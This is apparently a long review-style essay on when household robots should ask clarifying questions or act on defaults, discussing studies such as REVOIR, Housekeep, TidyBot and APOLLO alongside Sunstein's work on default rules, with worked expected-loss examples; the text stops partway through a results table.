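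A robot that often fails to follow answers should also ask less. Suppose it does what it intends with probability f, and otherwise the result is as bad as a wrong guess. The value of a perfect answer then falls from (1 − p)L to f(1 − p)L, because the answer helps only when the robot succeeds in acting on it. With the earlier losses of 5 for the wrong milk and 1 for a question, the confidence threshold falls from 80% to about 69% if f is 0.65, roughly the teacher's rate.

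REVOIR with examples asks two questions and scores within ten points of the teacher, so more questions could add little unless the planner also got better at following the answers. Llama 3.1 70B dates from 2024, and a current model would probably leave out the butter less often. The user's answers would then help more, because the model still couldn't predict without asking that Ron wants milk in the bowl first.

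### When the user can correct the result

A robot may not need to ask if the user can easily correct a mistake afterwards. To allow for this, REVOIR adds the value of a second attempt to the value of acting. In the coffee example, suppose the user can say "iced, please" and that the correction, including the ice, reduces the value of the result by 2. Acting first is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 9.6, compared with 9 for asking, so the robot should make hot coffee and wait to hear if it's wrong.

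*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* tests this on CondAmbigQA, where a user might ask who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street* without specifying the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. The conversation ended after the assistant's first answer in one condition, while in the other the simulated user could explain what it meant and the assistant could try again.

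How many questions REVOIR asks depends on a setting for how many words the user is willing to read and write. At the highest setting, with Llama 3.1 8B, it asked 5.6 questions when its answer was final and 2.6 when the user could correct it. The user made 1.3 corrections on average, so the total number of exchanges fell from 5.6 to 3.9, with almost the same accuracy. At the lowest setting, questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0, but corrections brought the total to 2.2. Allowing corrections therefore reduced the total only where REVOIR would otherwise have asked many questions.

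Other methods didn't adjust this way. ReAct, a common technique in which the model writes out a thought before each action, asked 3.8 questions when its answer was final and 4.5 when the user could correct it, even though its prompt included a note that it could answer sooner and use the feedback.

We should be careful about applying this result to chores. A user can correct a wrong answer about a film with one sentence, but somebody may have to physically undo a mistake in a kitchen, if it can be undone at all. REVOIR also sets the chance of a correction to 1 minus the probability that its best guess is right, which assumes that the user notices and mentions every mistake. ADAPT's users answer questions but never volunteer corrections, so the experiment hasn't been repeated there.

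The same study found that models asked less when they reasoned more. The researchers ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, the model asked very few clarifying questions, and its accuracy improved little and unevenly. They saw similar trends with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. They think the models used the extra reasoning to write a better answer, without considering whether they had understood the question.

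This seems to conflict with Derner's finding that a short reasoning step helped small models recognize ambiguous commands. But Derner's models had to classify the command, so they were reasoning about the ambiguity itself. A planner that has to produce a breakfast can reason entirely about the breakfast and never consider whether the command is ambiguous. A designer who wants the planner to ask should probably add a separate step where it checks whether it knows enough.

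Gemini often avoided the choice by answering several versions of the question at once. For example, it listed the actors from four productions of *Miracle on 34th Street*, and the scoring didn't penalize the extra length. With some reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions. A robot can occasionally cover more than one preference too, for example by putting the milk next to the coffee, but it usually has to choose one, such as whether to poach or scramble an egg.

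### What simulated users can show

None of these studies shows Reflection-DPO or REVOIR working on a physical robot. In ADAPT's kitchen, actions such as pouring milk are represented as text, so physical failures such as dropping the carton don't occur. The people are also simulated, which has a more direct effect on the results about asking.

Simulated users are still useful for comparing planners. Every planner can be tested with the same 16 users, who don't get tired or change their minds between tests. ADAPT also scores the breakfast with programs instead of asking the simulated user for an opinion, so a user's politeness can't raise the score. A planner that does much better than another under these conditions is probably better at learning or using preferences that the user can state clearly.

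However, these users may be unusually easy for REVOIR to predict. In its ADAPT tests, the same Llama model plays the user and predicts the user's answers, with almost identical instructions. The predictions are based on guessed preferences and the actual answers on the true ones, but both are written in the same model's style. A person might answer less predictably, for example by responding to a question about toppings by saying that she's running late.

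REVOIR was also tested with less helpful users on CondAmbigQA. When one reply in five was a brush-off such as "Just go with your best guess", it still had the highest accuracy in the condition without corrections. The test doesn't cover people who give a confident answer and then dislike the result.

They also checked whether their simulated user was satisfied with the same factual answers as human readers. The two agreed in 72 of 89 cases, or 81%. But the readers were satisfied in 74 cases, so a simulated user that accepted everything would have agreed with them slightly more often. The simulated user accepted seven of the 15 answers that the readers rejected. It was therefore a poor guide to when a person would be unhappy, which matters most for a robot that relies on corrections.

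Larger studies of customer service found similar problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people and 31 language models playing customers in the same 165 tasks. The models were too cooperative, which inflated the assistant's success rate. They gave complete information early, showed little real uncertainty and seldom objected when the assistant made a mistake. On an index of resemblance to human users, the best model scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

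If people at home are similarly less forthcoming, two questions may not be enough to learn what REVOIR learned from ADAPT's users. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes further work in which assistants appeared to perform much worse when the simulated users were more realistic. Training a model specifically to imitate users doesn't guarantee realism, though. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, UserLM-8B, which was trained this way, scored 62.0, while the general-purpose GPT-4o scored 71.2.

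*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated customers overestimated the assistant's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. The simulations represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least well. Using a different model to simulate the customer changed the assistant's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

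A shift of that size in ADAPT would exceed REVOIR's lead of five to seven points over the planner that always asks, though it might raise or lower both scores together. The difference of 20 in the number of questions they ask is much harder to dismiss. These results suggest that a few well-chosen questions can help about as much as constant asking, but they don't show that a robot in a real household would need to ask only two.

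ADAPT also can't show whether its preferences are the ones people care about. Its users always know what they want and can put it into words. But a person who has never thought about whether the milk goes in first may invent an answer because the robot asked, and the robot could then follow that invented preference for months.

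## When is a default predictable enough to act on?

The predictability position holds that a robot doesn't need to ask when it can predict the answer. A default can be predictable in two senses. It is *accurate* if the robot can guess what a user it has never met would want, and *foreseeable* if the user knows beforehand what the robot will do. Leaving every clean glass on the counter is foreseeable, though few people want their glasses there. If the robot instead works out the most likely cupboard anew each evening, it may usually choose well, but the user won't know where to look.

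### How far strangers agree

To test robots that tidy up without instructions, *Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022) asked 372 people on an online task marketplace where household objects belong. Given an object and a room, participants sorted the room's furniture and surfaces into places where the object would be in a tidy home, places where it would be in an untidy one, and places where it would hardly ever be. Ten people judged each combination of 268 kinds of object and 17 kinds of room.

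The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which compares the share of matching answers, P_o, with the share that would match by chance, P_e:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Kappa is 0 if people agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. For about 90% of the data, agreement was fair to moderate, which usually means a kappa between 0.2 and 0.6. If 40% of answers would match by chance, a kappa of 0.4 means that 64% match. People agreed most about sports equipment, tools and stationery, and least about fruit, medicines and packaged food. These figures overstate the agreement a robot would find among its users, because Kant and colleagues kept only the eight most similar answers out of every ten, and a robot can't leave out the users who disagree.

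Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, had 63 people drag objects into place in pictures of a kitchen and a living room. To compare two people's arrangements, they divided the number of placements the two had in common by the number of different placements in both together. This measure, the Jaccard similarity J, averaged 0.33 in the kitchen and 0.22 in the living room. Since everyone put each object in exactly one place, two people who agree about m of n objects have J = m/(2n − m), so

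m/n = 2J / (1 + J)

Two strangers therefore agreed about roughly 50% of the kitchen objects and 36% of the living-room objects.

Two of the kitchen participants both put the cutlery in the drawers, the kettle on the countertop, the spice jar in an upper cupboard and the surface cleaner in a lower cabinet. But one kept the apples and bananas in the fridge, while the other kept them in a bowl on the kitchen island. They also disagreed about where to put the potatoes, crackers, shopping bags and tea towel.

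### From agreement to a probability

To decide whether to act, the robot needs p, the probability that a stranger will be content with its best guess. If a share sᵢ of people choose place i, the robot's best guess is the commonest place, and the chance that it matches a stranger's choice is the largest share, s_max. Fashae and colleagues don't report these shares, but their agreement figures limit what s_max can be. Two people chosen at random pick the same place with probability Σsᵢ², and

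s_max² ≤ Σsᵢ² ≤ s_max

So s_max lies between the agreement rate and its square root. On average, a robot that put each object in its most common place would match a stranger's choice for about 50–70% of the kitchen objects and 36–60% of the living-room objects.

With the earlier penalties of 1 for a question and 2 for a misplaced glass, the threshold for acting was 0.5. The robot could therefore put away most things in the kitchen without asking, while defaults for the living room could fall above or below the threshold. These are averages, so the robot should still treat cutlery and apples differently.

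As with the ceramic and glass mugs, p can also be higher than the share of people whose first choice the robot matches. In Housekeep, Kant and colleagues let participants accept several places for the same object and counted a placement as correct if more than half accepted it. If seven in ten people accept the upper cupboard for mugs but only four in ten rank it first, p is 0.7.

The cut-off of one half, the same as the threshold for the glass, is reasonable for a mug but far too low for medicine, which could end up within a child's reach. Ten answers are also too few for the robot to rely on when a mistake would be serious. If seven people in ten accept a place, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

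### Why people choose a place

Fashae and colleagues also tested four possible reasons why people arranged items as they did. Participants rated 12 statements, three for each reason, such as "I placed each item based on my everyday routine". A factor analysis, which finds statements that people tend to rate alike, produced four groups that broadly matched the four reasons. Together, the groups accounted for 61% of the variation in the ratings.

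The table shows how the odds of higher satisfaction with an arrangement changed when a participant's rating for a reason rose by one standard deviation. The last column shows what a robot would have to know to use that reason.

| Reason | Odds of higher satisfaction | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| Practicality of the space: the object fits there | × 3.0 | The layout of the room |
| Habitual convenience: things in frequent use are easy to reach | × 1.9 | The user's routine |
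| Objects that belong together: related things are close to each other | × 3.1 | Which objects people use together |
| Common-sense fit: most people would look there | × 1.6, possibly chance | Conventions |

Participants rated practicality and habit as more important than the other two. Of their explanations for where they placed items, 60% involved practicality, 30% habit and 15% common sense. The figure for common sense may understate its role, because people seldom mention what they take for granted, such as keeping surface cleaner out of the fridge. Fashae and colleagues suggest that common sense rules out some places before the other reasons come into play. If so, a new robot can use conventions to rule out some cupboards, but choosing among the rest often depends on a routine it hasn't seen.

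They also built a planner that weighted the four reasons by a participant's questionnaire answers. For four selected participants, it matched 80% and 90% of placements in the kitchen, and 40% and 60% in the living room. In the living room, it twice put a throw pillow in a decorative bowl. They report no results for a planner without individual weights, so we can't tell how much the questionnaire helped.

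### Knowing what the robot will do

If users can foresee a default, only those who want something else need to speak up. Grice's argument that silence is informative relies on this. A less accurate default can therefore be better than a more accurate one if users can foresee it more easily.

A default that users can foresee can be better than a more popular one that they can't. Suppose 70 of 100 users want the first default, all 100 know what it is, and 27 of the 30 who want something else say so in time. Three users then get the wrong result. The second default suits 90 users, but nobody can foresee it, so nobody speaks up and ten get the wrong result. If speaking up has a loss of c and a wrong result has a loss of L, the total loss is 27c + 3L for the first default and 10L for the second, so the first is better if c is below about 0.26L. If answering a question has a loss of 1 and a misplaced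 glass has a loss of 2, speaking up must be less than about half as much bother as answering a question. For the wrong milk, with a loss of 5, speaking up can be slightly more bother than a question.

It is hard to predict what a robot will do when it improvises. *REX* (Lee, Praveena and Mutlu, 2024) studied people's reactions to such robots with six short stories in which a robot couldn't carry out a request as given. The study recruited 162 people online, 27 for each story, and each person saw four versions of one story. In the first version, the robot did nothing and explained nothing. In the other three, it improvised and gave increasingly full explanations.

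| What the robot did | Answers calling it appropriate |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with no explanation | 24.6% |
| Improvised and named the type of problem | 47.5% |
| Improvised and explained the problem | 67.9% |
| Improvised and explained both the problem and its solution | 76.5% |

In one story, a user asks the robot to clean the kitchen table, but someone else has told it not to touch the table. The robot cleans the counter instead, because the user normally does that before dinner. One participant called this "creepy" and asked, "How did it even get to know my routine?" In the versions where the robot improvised, 37% judged its action inappropriate, close to the average of about 34% for the six stories.

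A robot that chose a drink partly from the user's past habits was less controversial: 18% judged its action inappropriate. People apparently don't object to every use of their habits. Someone who asks for "a drink" knows the robot must pick one, but a request for a clean table gives the user no reason to expect a clean counter. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the two stories differ in other ways and the counter was not what the user had asked for.

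Explanations can also help people predict what a robot will do next time. In about a quarter of the responses to the two fullest explanations, participants said the details helped them understand what the robot could do and how to word later requests. One planned to ask the robot to put the groceries in "the kitchen" and let it choose the exact place. The participants, who were in the United States and had an average age of 26.5, were responding to written stories rather than living with a robot.

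Lee and colleagues then interviewed 24 people who had talked with a physical robot about similar events. Eight considered privacy, in stories where the robot read text messages or listened to conversations, and four of those eight thought the risk was severe. Four wanted the robot to improvise only within limits set by the user, such as which information it could use and which rooms it could enter.

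### A common default, a personal one or a required choice

In *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2012) compares three options for pensions, insurance and privacy settings: one default for everybody, a default fitted to each person, and a rule that requires people to choose. A personal default can come from someone's own past choices or from those of similar people, as in collaborative filtering. He argues that the best option depends on the burden of making decisions and the harm from errors. A robot's decision to ask or act depends on much the same factors.

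Most of his conditions also apply in a home:

| Condition | Option it favors | Does it hold in a home? |
|---|---|---|
| The choice is unfamiliar and confusing | Common default | Seldom, though it may for a dishwasher programme |
| People would rather not choose | Common or personal default | Usually, since they have handed over the chore |
| People differ in relevant ways | Personal default or required choice | Yes for fruit, much less for cutlery |
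| Whoever sets the default knows little about the people | Required choice | Yes, when the robot is new |
| Whoever sets the default is trustworthy | Personal default | It depends partly on the manufacturer |

Trust would matter if, for example, the robot ordered its manufacturer's own detergent by default. Shopping may need special caution even if people trust the robot. In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014), Sunstein reports that most people he surveyed preferred choosing for themselves to "predictive shopping", in which a seller acts on a prediction of what they want.

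Family members already know one another, unlike the customers of a pension scheme. Sunstein points out that spouses order for each other in restaurants and friends choose on each other's behalf, while strangers have to rely on common defaults. A new robot is in the stranger's position. Sunstein thinks personal defaults offer almost all the advantages of choosing for oneself, provided they are accurate and people can opt out. *Deciding by Default*, the later version of the paper, has the more cautious "most (not all)". One loss is the chance to learn by choosing, which probably matters little for cupboards but could matter to a teenager learning to cook.

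Personal defaults also require personal information. According to The Regulatory Review's *Active Choosing versus Default Rules*, Sunstein suggested requiring people to choose their own privacy settings. This fits some interviewees' wish to set limits on the robot. Asking the family once whether the robot may learn from their routine would probably have prevented some of the discomfort about the counter.

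A robot should be careful about treating a lack of complaints as approval. Sunstein gives three reasons people keep defaults: changing them takes effort, people assume someone sensible chose them, and they judge any alternative by what they would lose. Clear preferences can overcome all three. About 80% of American women change their names when they marry, although the legal default is to keep them. Only about a quarter of employees in a British savings plan still had its unusually high default contribution after a year, and those with lower incomes were more likely to keep it. A user who firmly wants half a glass of juice will probably say so, but one who mildly dislikes where the robot puts the mugs may leave them there for months, especially if she has more pressing worries.

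The option most people prefer can also be the wrong default. Sunstein imagines that 55% of people slightly prefer option A and 45% strongly prefer option B, and recommends B. Suppose A is a high shelf and B is a low one. If the low shelf causes a loss of 1 for each person in the majority and the high shelf causes a loss of 10 for each person in the minority, the average loss is 0.55 for the low shelf and 4.5 for the high one. The robot should use the low shelf, even though most people prefer the high one.

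### When reasonable people want different actions

Sometimes people would disagree about what a robot should do even if they knew everything about the situation. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) compiles 8,707 household situations of this sort, with an average of nearly seven possible actions for each. In one, there is water on the hallway floor and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot could mop the floor before someone slips, or try to comfort her. In another, a robot is clearing out a storage area when the owner stops to look through some mementos. The robot could carry on with the other boxes or wait.

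Language models wrote the situations and actions, starting from World Values Survey details about people in 64 countries. They also wrote the affected people's reactions, and an image model produced the pictures. The dataset therefore contains many plausible disagreements, but it doesn't measure how many real people would want each action, so it can't be used to find p for the crying woman.

Han and colleagues used it to test ten vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. When the models chose freely, they tended to favor safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. A robot with such a model could have defaults consistent enough for someone who knows it well to predict. But there would still be no evidence that its users share those priorities, and the counter story suggests that some would not.

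### The same people every time

A default that is right 90% of the time could suit every user on nine evenings out of ten, for example if they usually want half a glass of juice but sometimes want a full one. It could also suit nine users in ten every evening and never suit the tenth. The expected loss for one evening is the same in both cases. But over 30 evenings, with a loss of 2 for each mistake, every user in the first case loses about 6, while in the second case nine users lose nothing and the tenth loses 60.

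For the juice, the user has to speak up on the unusual evenings, because the robot can't predict the next one from a single correction. If a default never suits someone, though, correcting the robot once could prevent all later mistakes, provided it remembers. The robot should therefore be readier to ask about a gap where people differ from one another but each person is consistent.

The burden becomes more uneven if the same people are in the minority for many defaults. Suppose a robot has 20 defaults, and each is wrong for 10% of users. The average user has two wrong defaults. If the disagreements are unrelated, most users have a few. If the same tenth of users disagrees every time, each of them has 20 and everyone else has none. Real households are probably somewhere in between, but someone who uses a wheelchair, or who grew up with different kitchen customs, could easily find many defaults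 wrong at once, and would find the robot tiresome even though they could predict what it would do.

### Announcing the default

The robot could announce a default the first time it matters and make it easy to change, for example by saying, "I'll keep the glasses left of the sink unless you'd like them somewhere else." People would then need to respond only if they wanted something different, and only once.

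Whether this is better than asking depends on how many people object when they should. Suppose listening to the announcement has a loss of 0.3, objecting has a loss of 1, and nine in ten of those who want another cupboard object. The rest put up with the wrong cupboard for 30 evenings at a loss of 2 each time. The average loss is

0.3 + (1 − p)(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 60) = 0.3 + 6.9(1 − p)

Asking everyone once has a loss of 1, so announcing is better only if the default suits at least about 90% of people. But people who stay silent probably mind a wrong default less than those who object. If the wrong cupboard has a loss of only 0.5 an evening for the silent people, announcing is better when the default suits more than about 71% of people. The most common place for a kitchen object matches a stranger's choice about 50–70% of the time, so a new robot should announce where it will put the cutlery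 but ask about the fruit, unless people are much more flexible than their own arrangements suggest.

Users must also be able to change the default. Han and colleagues told models to prioritize one value, such as privacy. When this conflicted with a model's usual choice, the model picked a suitable action only 13–25% of the time, about as often as random choice would. Some models failed to identify which action served the value, but even those that identified it usually chose a different one. A user who told a robot running such a model to respect her privacy could reasonably but wrongly believe she had changed its behavior.

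The models were small, and additional training helped. One with 2 billion parameters improved from 18% to 78% on new situations from the same dataset. An instruction such as "glasses go on the low shelf" may also be easier to follow than one about privacy, because it specifies the action. Still, a manufacturer should check that corrections change what the robot does before relying on them to justify its defaults.

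A robot that keeps improving its guesses can become less predictable as it becomes more accurate. Sunstein notes that personal defaults could change daily or hourly. That may be harmless on a shopping website, where the customer sees the new setting before she pays, but a user who has learned that the glasses are left of the sink will look for them there tomorrow. If the robot finds a slightly better cupboard, it should leave the glasses where they are or tell her before it moves them.

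## How can a robot learn a household's habits from few examples?

According to the prior-knowledge position, a robot should act on what it has learned about its users and ask only where it has learned nothing. For example, a robot that has seen a family put its glasses left of the sink every evening for a month can put them there too, without knowing where most people keep theirs.

Learning from a few examples saves much effort only if the robot can apply what it learns to objects nobody has told it about. Suppose a kitchen has 20 kinds of object to put away and, as before, a question has a loss of 1 and a misplaced object has a loss of 2. Asking about everything has a loss of 20. If conventions give the right place 60% of the time, following them for everything has an expected loss of 20 × 0.4 × 2 = 16. If the robot asks about six objects and infers where the other 14 go with 90% accuracy,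 the expected loss is 6 + 14 × 0.1 × 2 = 8.8 on the first evening and 2.8 on later ones, even if it learns nothing more. But if the answers don't help it place the other 14, the expected loss on the first evening is 6 + 14 × 0.4 × 2 = 17.2, which is worse than following conventions for everything.

A robot can get its examples from placements the user describes, from the state of the home, or from a conversation. *EgoAsk* (2026) describes methods that follow objects over time to learn daily routines, and others that work out who owns an object from who carries it. A robot would need to know who owns each glass in a home where one person keeps hers on the low shelf and everyone else's go to the left of the sink.

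Learning individual habits isn't worthwhile for every object. Where nearly everyone behaves alike, a robot that personalizes may mistake chance variation for a habit, according to *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026), a paper on robots that look for things such as mugs and keys. The paper's method combines an estimate based on people in general with one based on the residents' traits, weighting them differently depending on the object. Fashae and colleagues found that two strangers agree about roughly half the objects in a kitchen, which leaves a robot many individual habits to learn there.

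### Borrowing from people who sort things alike

In *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015) predicted whether a person would keep two objects on the same shelf, using the answers of people who had sorted other objects much as that person had. They adapted the method from online shops, which recommend products to a customer based on the purchases of customers with similar histories.

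They surveyed 1,284 people online about 179 pairs drawn from 22 kinds of groceries. Each person said whether she would put the two items together for about 30 of the pairs, and the team scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. The predicted answer of person j about pair i is

r̂ᵢⱼ = μ + bᵢ + bⱼ + sᵢ · tⱼ

Here μ is the average of all answers, bᵢ is how much more readily people put this pair together than other pairs, and bⱼ is how much more readily this person puts things together than other people do. The last term multiplies a short list of numbers describing the pair by a list describing the person's tastes. The program picks the numbers that best fit the known answers, and nobody decides in advance what they stand for. They may end up separating people who sort by shape from people who sort by use.

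In an invented example, μ is 0.4, people put wine glasses and tumblers together more often than most pairs (+0.2), this user separates things slightly more than most people (−0.1), and her tastes add 0.3. The prediction is 0.8, so the two kinds of glass probably belong together. After predicting every pair, the program divides the objects among the available shelves, separating as few well-matched pairs as possible.

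The robot can learn about a new user by looking at her shelves, scoring each pair of objects 1 if they share a shelf and 0 if they don't. It can also ask her about a few pairs, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. When Abdo and colleagues tested this with eight known answers, the predictions had an F-score of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for a method that gave everyone the average answer. The F-score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a method makes false predictions or misses true cases. When they chose the pairs at random, they needed at least 12 answers to do as well.

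With 12 answers, 65% of the predictions were exactly right, compared with 50% when predicting the average answer. But both methods mistook a yes for a no, or the reverse, about 2.5% of the time. Nearly all the improvement came from telling "maybe" apart from a definite answer.

The method predicts which things belong together but not where they belong. In a kitchen with empty cupboards, it could group the glasses correctly and still put them all on the wrong side of the sink. One mug already in the left-hand cupboard might be enough to show the robot which side to use, but a single object can also mislead it. In a demonstration, moving the coffee from beside the tea to beside the flour made the program put cake mix and sugar on different shelves. A guest could have the same effect by putting the coffee back in the wrong place.

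For objects missing from the survey, the program uses the category lists of online shops. Robohub's *Watch this service robot predict your organizing preferences* (2016) gives the example of cake mix, which the robot can learn to group with flour because shops tend to list both under baking. When the team tested this by treating each grocery as new, the program could not make a prediction for bread or candy.

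Knowing which pairs of objects someone wants together doesn't fully determine an arrangement. Someone may want pasta beside the rice and beside the tomato sauce, but not want the rice beside the sauce. In one experiment, sixteen people answered questions about every pair among 11 objects, and a program arranged the objects using those answers instead of predictions. Only five people accepted the result unchanged, and on average people moved two objects.

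### Preferences as weighted defaults

Pineda, Hernández and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative and Conceptual Inference in Service Robots*, stored preferences as explicit rules in the knowledge base of a robot called Golem-III. Each rule has a weight, and when rules conflict, the robot follows the one with the lowest weight. For a drink, the place where the robot last saw it has a weight of 1, the drinks shelf 2, the snacks shelf 3 and the food shelf 4. The robot therefore starts with the place where it last saw the drink, or with the drinks shelf if it hasn't seen the drink before.

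Some of these defaults apply only under certain conditions. If the user is back from work and tired, Golem-III expects to find him in the living room (weight 1). If he has asked for something to eat or drink, it expects to find him in the dining room (weight 2). A rule about one object also overrides a rule about its whole class. In the supper-table home, the robot could store "glasses go left of the sink" alongside "her own glass goes on the low shelf" without contradiction.

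In a demonstration, the robot Golem-III looks for noodles on the food shelf and finds them on the snacks shelf. It asks whether to make that shelf the preferred place for noodles, and the user agrees. It also finds a Coke on the snacks shelf, suggests that the user's child misplaced it, and offers to take it back to the drinks shelf. Asking in both cases was sensible, because an object in an unexpected place may reflect a changed habit or a mistake, and Golem-III could not tell which from the shelf alone. Pineda and colleagues don't report how often the robot's explanations are right.

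Golem-III can recall a stored preference exactly, but it doesn't automatically apply that preference to other objects. Objects inherit rules from their class but don't pass their own rules up to it, so a new shelf for the noodles doesn't change the expected location of the biscuits. If the user says that wine glasses go in the top cupboard, somebody still has to add a rule for champagne flutes, or define a class that includes both and give it suitable weights.

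### From placements to a rule

In 2023 Wu, Antonova and colleagues, in *TidyBot*, used a language model to extend a few examples to new objects. The same steps would work for the glasses as follows:

1. The user gives four placements. The wine glass and the champagne flute go in the top cupboard, and the water tumbler and the juice glass go left of the sink.
2. The program writes these placements as lines of computer code and has the language model complete a comment summarizing them. The model writes, "Put stemmed glasses in the top cupboard and everyday glasses left of the sink."
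3. The robot has to put away a sherry glass, which wasn't among the examples. The program gives the model the summary, the list of cupboards and the new object, and the model chooses the top cupboard.

The summary also makes it easier for the robot to recognize what it is holding. The program takes the categories from the rule, so the image classifier only has to tell a stemmed glass from an everyday one, rather than name each glass. In tests, the classifier was right in 95.5% of images when choosing among the rule's categories, and in 70.7% when choosing among the names of all the objects in that test.

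To measure how well the rules apply to new objects, Wu and colleagues wrote 96 scenarios set in living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each has two to five places to put things, with two example objects and two new objects for each place.

| What the language model had | New objects placed correctly |
|---|---|
| Common sense only | 45.6% |
| The examples without a summary | 78.5% |
| The examples and its own summary | 91.2% |
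| A summary written by a person | 97.5% |

Writing the rule down before using it made a large difference. In the paper's example, the user keeps light-colored clothes in a drawer and dark ones in a closet. When the model did not write this rule down first, it put black socks in the drawer with her white ones.

A real robot did each of eight ten-object clean-ups three times and put 85.0% of the objects in the right place. The language model chose the right place for every object the robot had located. The failures came from finding objects (92.5% success), recognizing them (95.5%) and handling them (96.2%), and these rates multiply to 85%.

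These results are weaker evidence about real homes. The user has to describe as many objects as the robot has to place, and the team wrote the scenarios around recognizable ways of sorting, such as by category or function. Forty people compared TidyBot's placements with those of a simpler method, and they preferred TidyBot's 47% of the time and the simpler method's 19%. But they were judging which placements better matched the examples, not where they would want things in their own kitchens.

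The model sometimes just listed the examples, which gives the robot no guidance about a sherry glass, or merged two places, writing "drawers" when the user had distinguished the top drawer from the bottom one. A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes than the version of GPT-3 in these tests.

### Leaving an object where it is

All these methods assume that every object has a proper place, but a user may want the glass of water beside her bed to stay there. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) presents APOLLO, which can leave an object unplaced. It makes most decisions with a small model of one user's habits in one room, and uses a language model when the small model's prediction is uncertain.

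The small model learns from five earlier arrangements of the room. The program removes up to six objects from an arrangement and trains the model to put them back, using up to eight such puzzles per arrangement. In the process, the model learns a list of 32 numbers for each object and each surface. The score for putting object x on surface s is

score(x, s) = E(x) · (E(s) + c_s + α_s g) + b_s

E(x) and E(s) are the lists for the object and the surface, and c_s is the average list of the objects already on that surface. g summarizes the whole room, α_s sets how much the room matters for this surface, and b_s is a general tendency to use the surface. If the user keeps her tumblers with her juice glasses, a shelf that already holds juice glasses should get a higher score for a tumbler. "Unplaced" is scored as one more option alongside the surfaces.

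The program turns the scores into probabilities and subtracts the second-highest from the highest. If the difference is below a threshold, the language model decides. With a threshold of 0.15, a glass with probabilities of 0.70 for the left cupboard and 0.15 for the top one goes into the left cupboard without consulting the language model. If the probabilities are 0.48 and 0.40, the difference is 0.08, so the language model decides.

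Like KnowNo's cut-off, this threshold doesn't depend on how bad a mistake would be. The language model's only information about the family comes from the earlier arrangements and the current room, so it can't resolve every uncertainty.

Collin and Ayub tested APOLLO on two datasets. PARSEC contains arrangements for 72 users, each on a single piece of furniture, and every object must be placed. A language model generated the other dataset, APOR, which has 30 users with ten styles of organizing, five rooms per user and six arrangements per room. One style keeps everything within easy reach, another displays as much as possible, and a third leaves most things out of the room's arrangement. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

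| Method | PARSEC | APOR, all decisions | APOR, objects to put away | APOR, objects to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APOLLO | 61 | 39 | 25 | 47 |
| Small model alone | 59 | 38 | 17 | 56 |
| Language model alone | 59 | 25 | 30 | 22 |

Two other methods did worse on PARSEC. A version of TidyBot that saw one randomly chosen arrangement scored 44%. APRICOT, which normally asks the user questions but could not do so here, scored 53%.

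On PARSEC, a small model trained on five arrangements did as well as GPT-4, and combining the two added two percentage points. On APOR, the combination scored only one point higher overall than the small model alone, even though it used the language model's answer in 57% of cases. The language model was better than the small model at putting objects away but worse at leaving them alone, so the losses partly offset the gains.

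The APOR scores are also low in absolute terms. Across the ten styles, about 30% of the objects awaiting a decision should stay unplaced, so a robot that never moved anything would score roughly 30%. That is better than the language model alone and only about nine points worse than APOLLO. A family would soon stop using a robot that put three in four objects on the wrong surface. Real families may be easier to learn from than the invented ones, but nobody has tested APOLLO with real users at home.

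Splitting the work between the two models makes APOLLO 4.3 times as fast on PARSEC and 1.8 times as fast on APOR as using the language model for everything. The small model can also run inside the home without sending anything out. The language model handled only 23% of the objects on PARSEC, but 62% of the scenes contained at least one of those objects. If the language model runs on a company's servers, some information about most clean-ups will still leave the house.

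In real homes, the robot will often find some objects already in the wrong place. Collin and Ayub tested this by misplacing one of five visible objects, or two of ten, and APOLLO's score fell by half a point at most. So a tumbler that a guest put on the wrong shelf needn't confuse the robot much that evening. But they didn't misplace objects in the five earlier arrangements, where the robot might take a guest's error for the family's habit.

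APOLLO leaves an object alone only when it predicts that the user wants it left. A robot could also do this when it is unsure where an object belongs. If it is only 40% sure which cupboard a glass belongs in, it shouldn't guess, but it could leave the glass on the counter. If the user then puts it away, the loss is 1, so this is as good as asking, and the robot can learn the answer by watching. But the user has then done the chore she gave the robot, so this works better for one unfamiliar glass than for a full dishwasher.

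### Talking first

A short conversation can give the robot rules before it has seen the user put anything away. In Hyk and Saisubramanian's version, CLIPR, a language model starts with about ten sample tasks that list the robot's options but not the user's choices. It looks for differences between the options that the user hasn't yet commented on, and asks about one of them. For the glasses, it might ask whether the user prefers to keep things near where she washes them or near where she uses them. It asks up to ten questions, stopping early if it judges that it has enough information, and then writes a numbered list of rules. These are the rules that raised accuracy on AmbiK's preference commands from 50% to 83%.

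CLIPR also assumes that the user accepts each later choice or gives the right one. If accuracy falls unusually far below its average, the model can ask another question and revise the rules, but it keeps a revision only if the new rules do at least as well as the old ones on earlier choices. This check helped when a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, though 5 of 13 proposed revisions still passed it on the household-tidying data.

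That data came from Housekeep, the survey of where people think household objects belong. For each object, the robot had to pick one of eight places.

| Method | Right place chosen |
|---|---|
| CLIPR | 47.8% |
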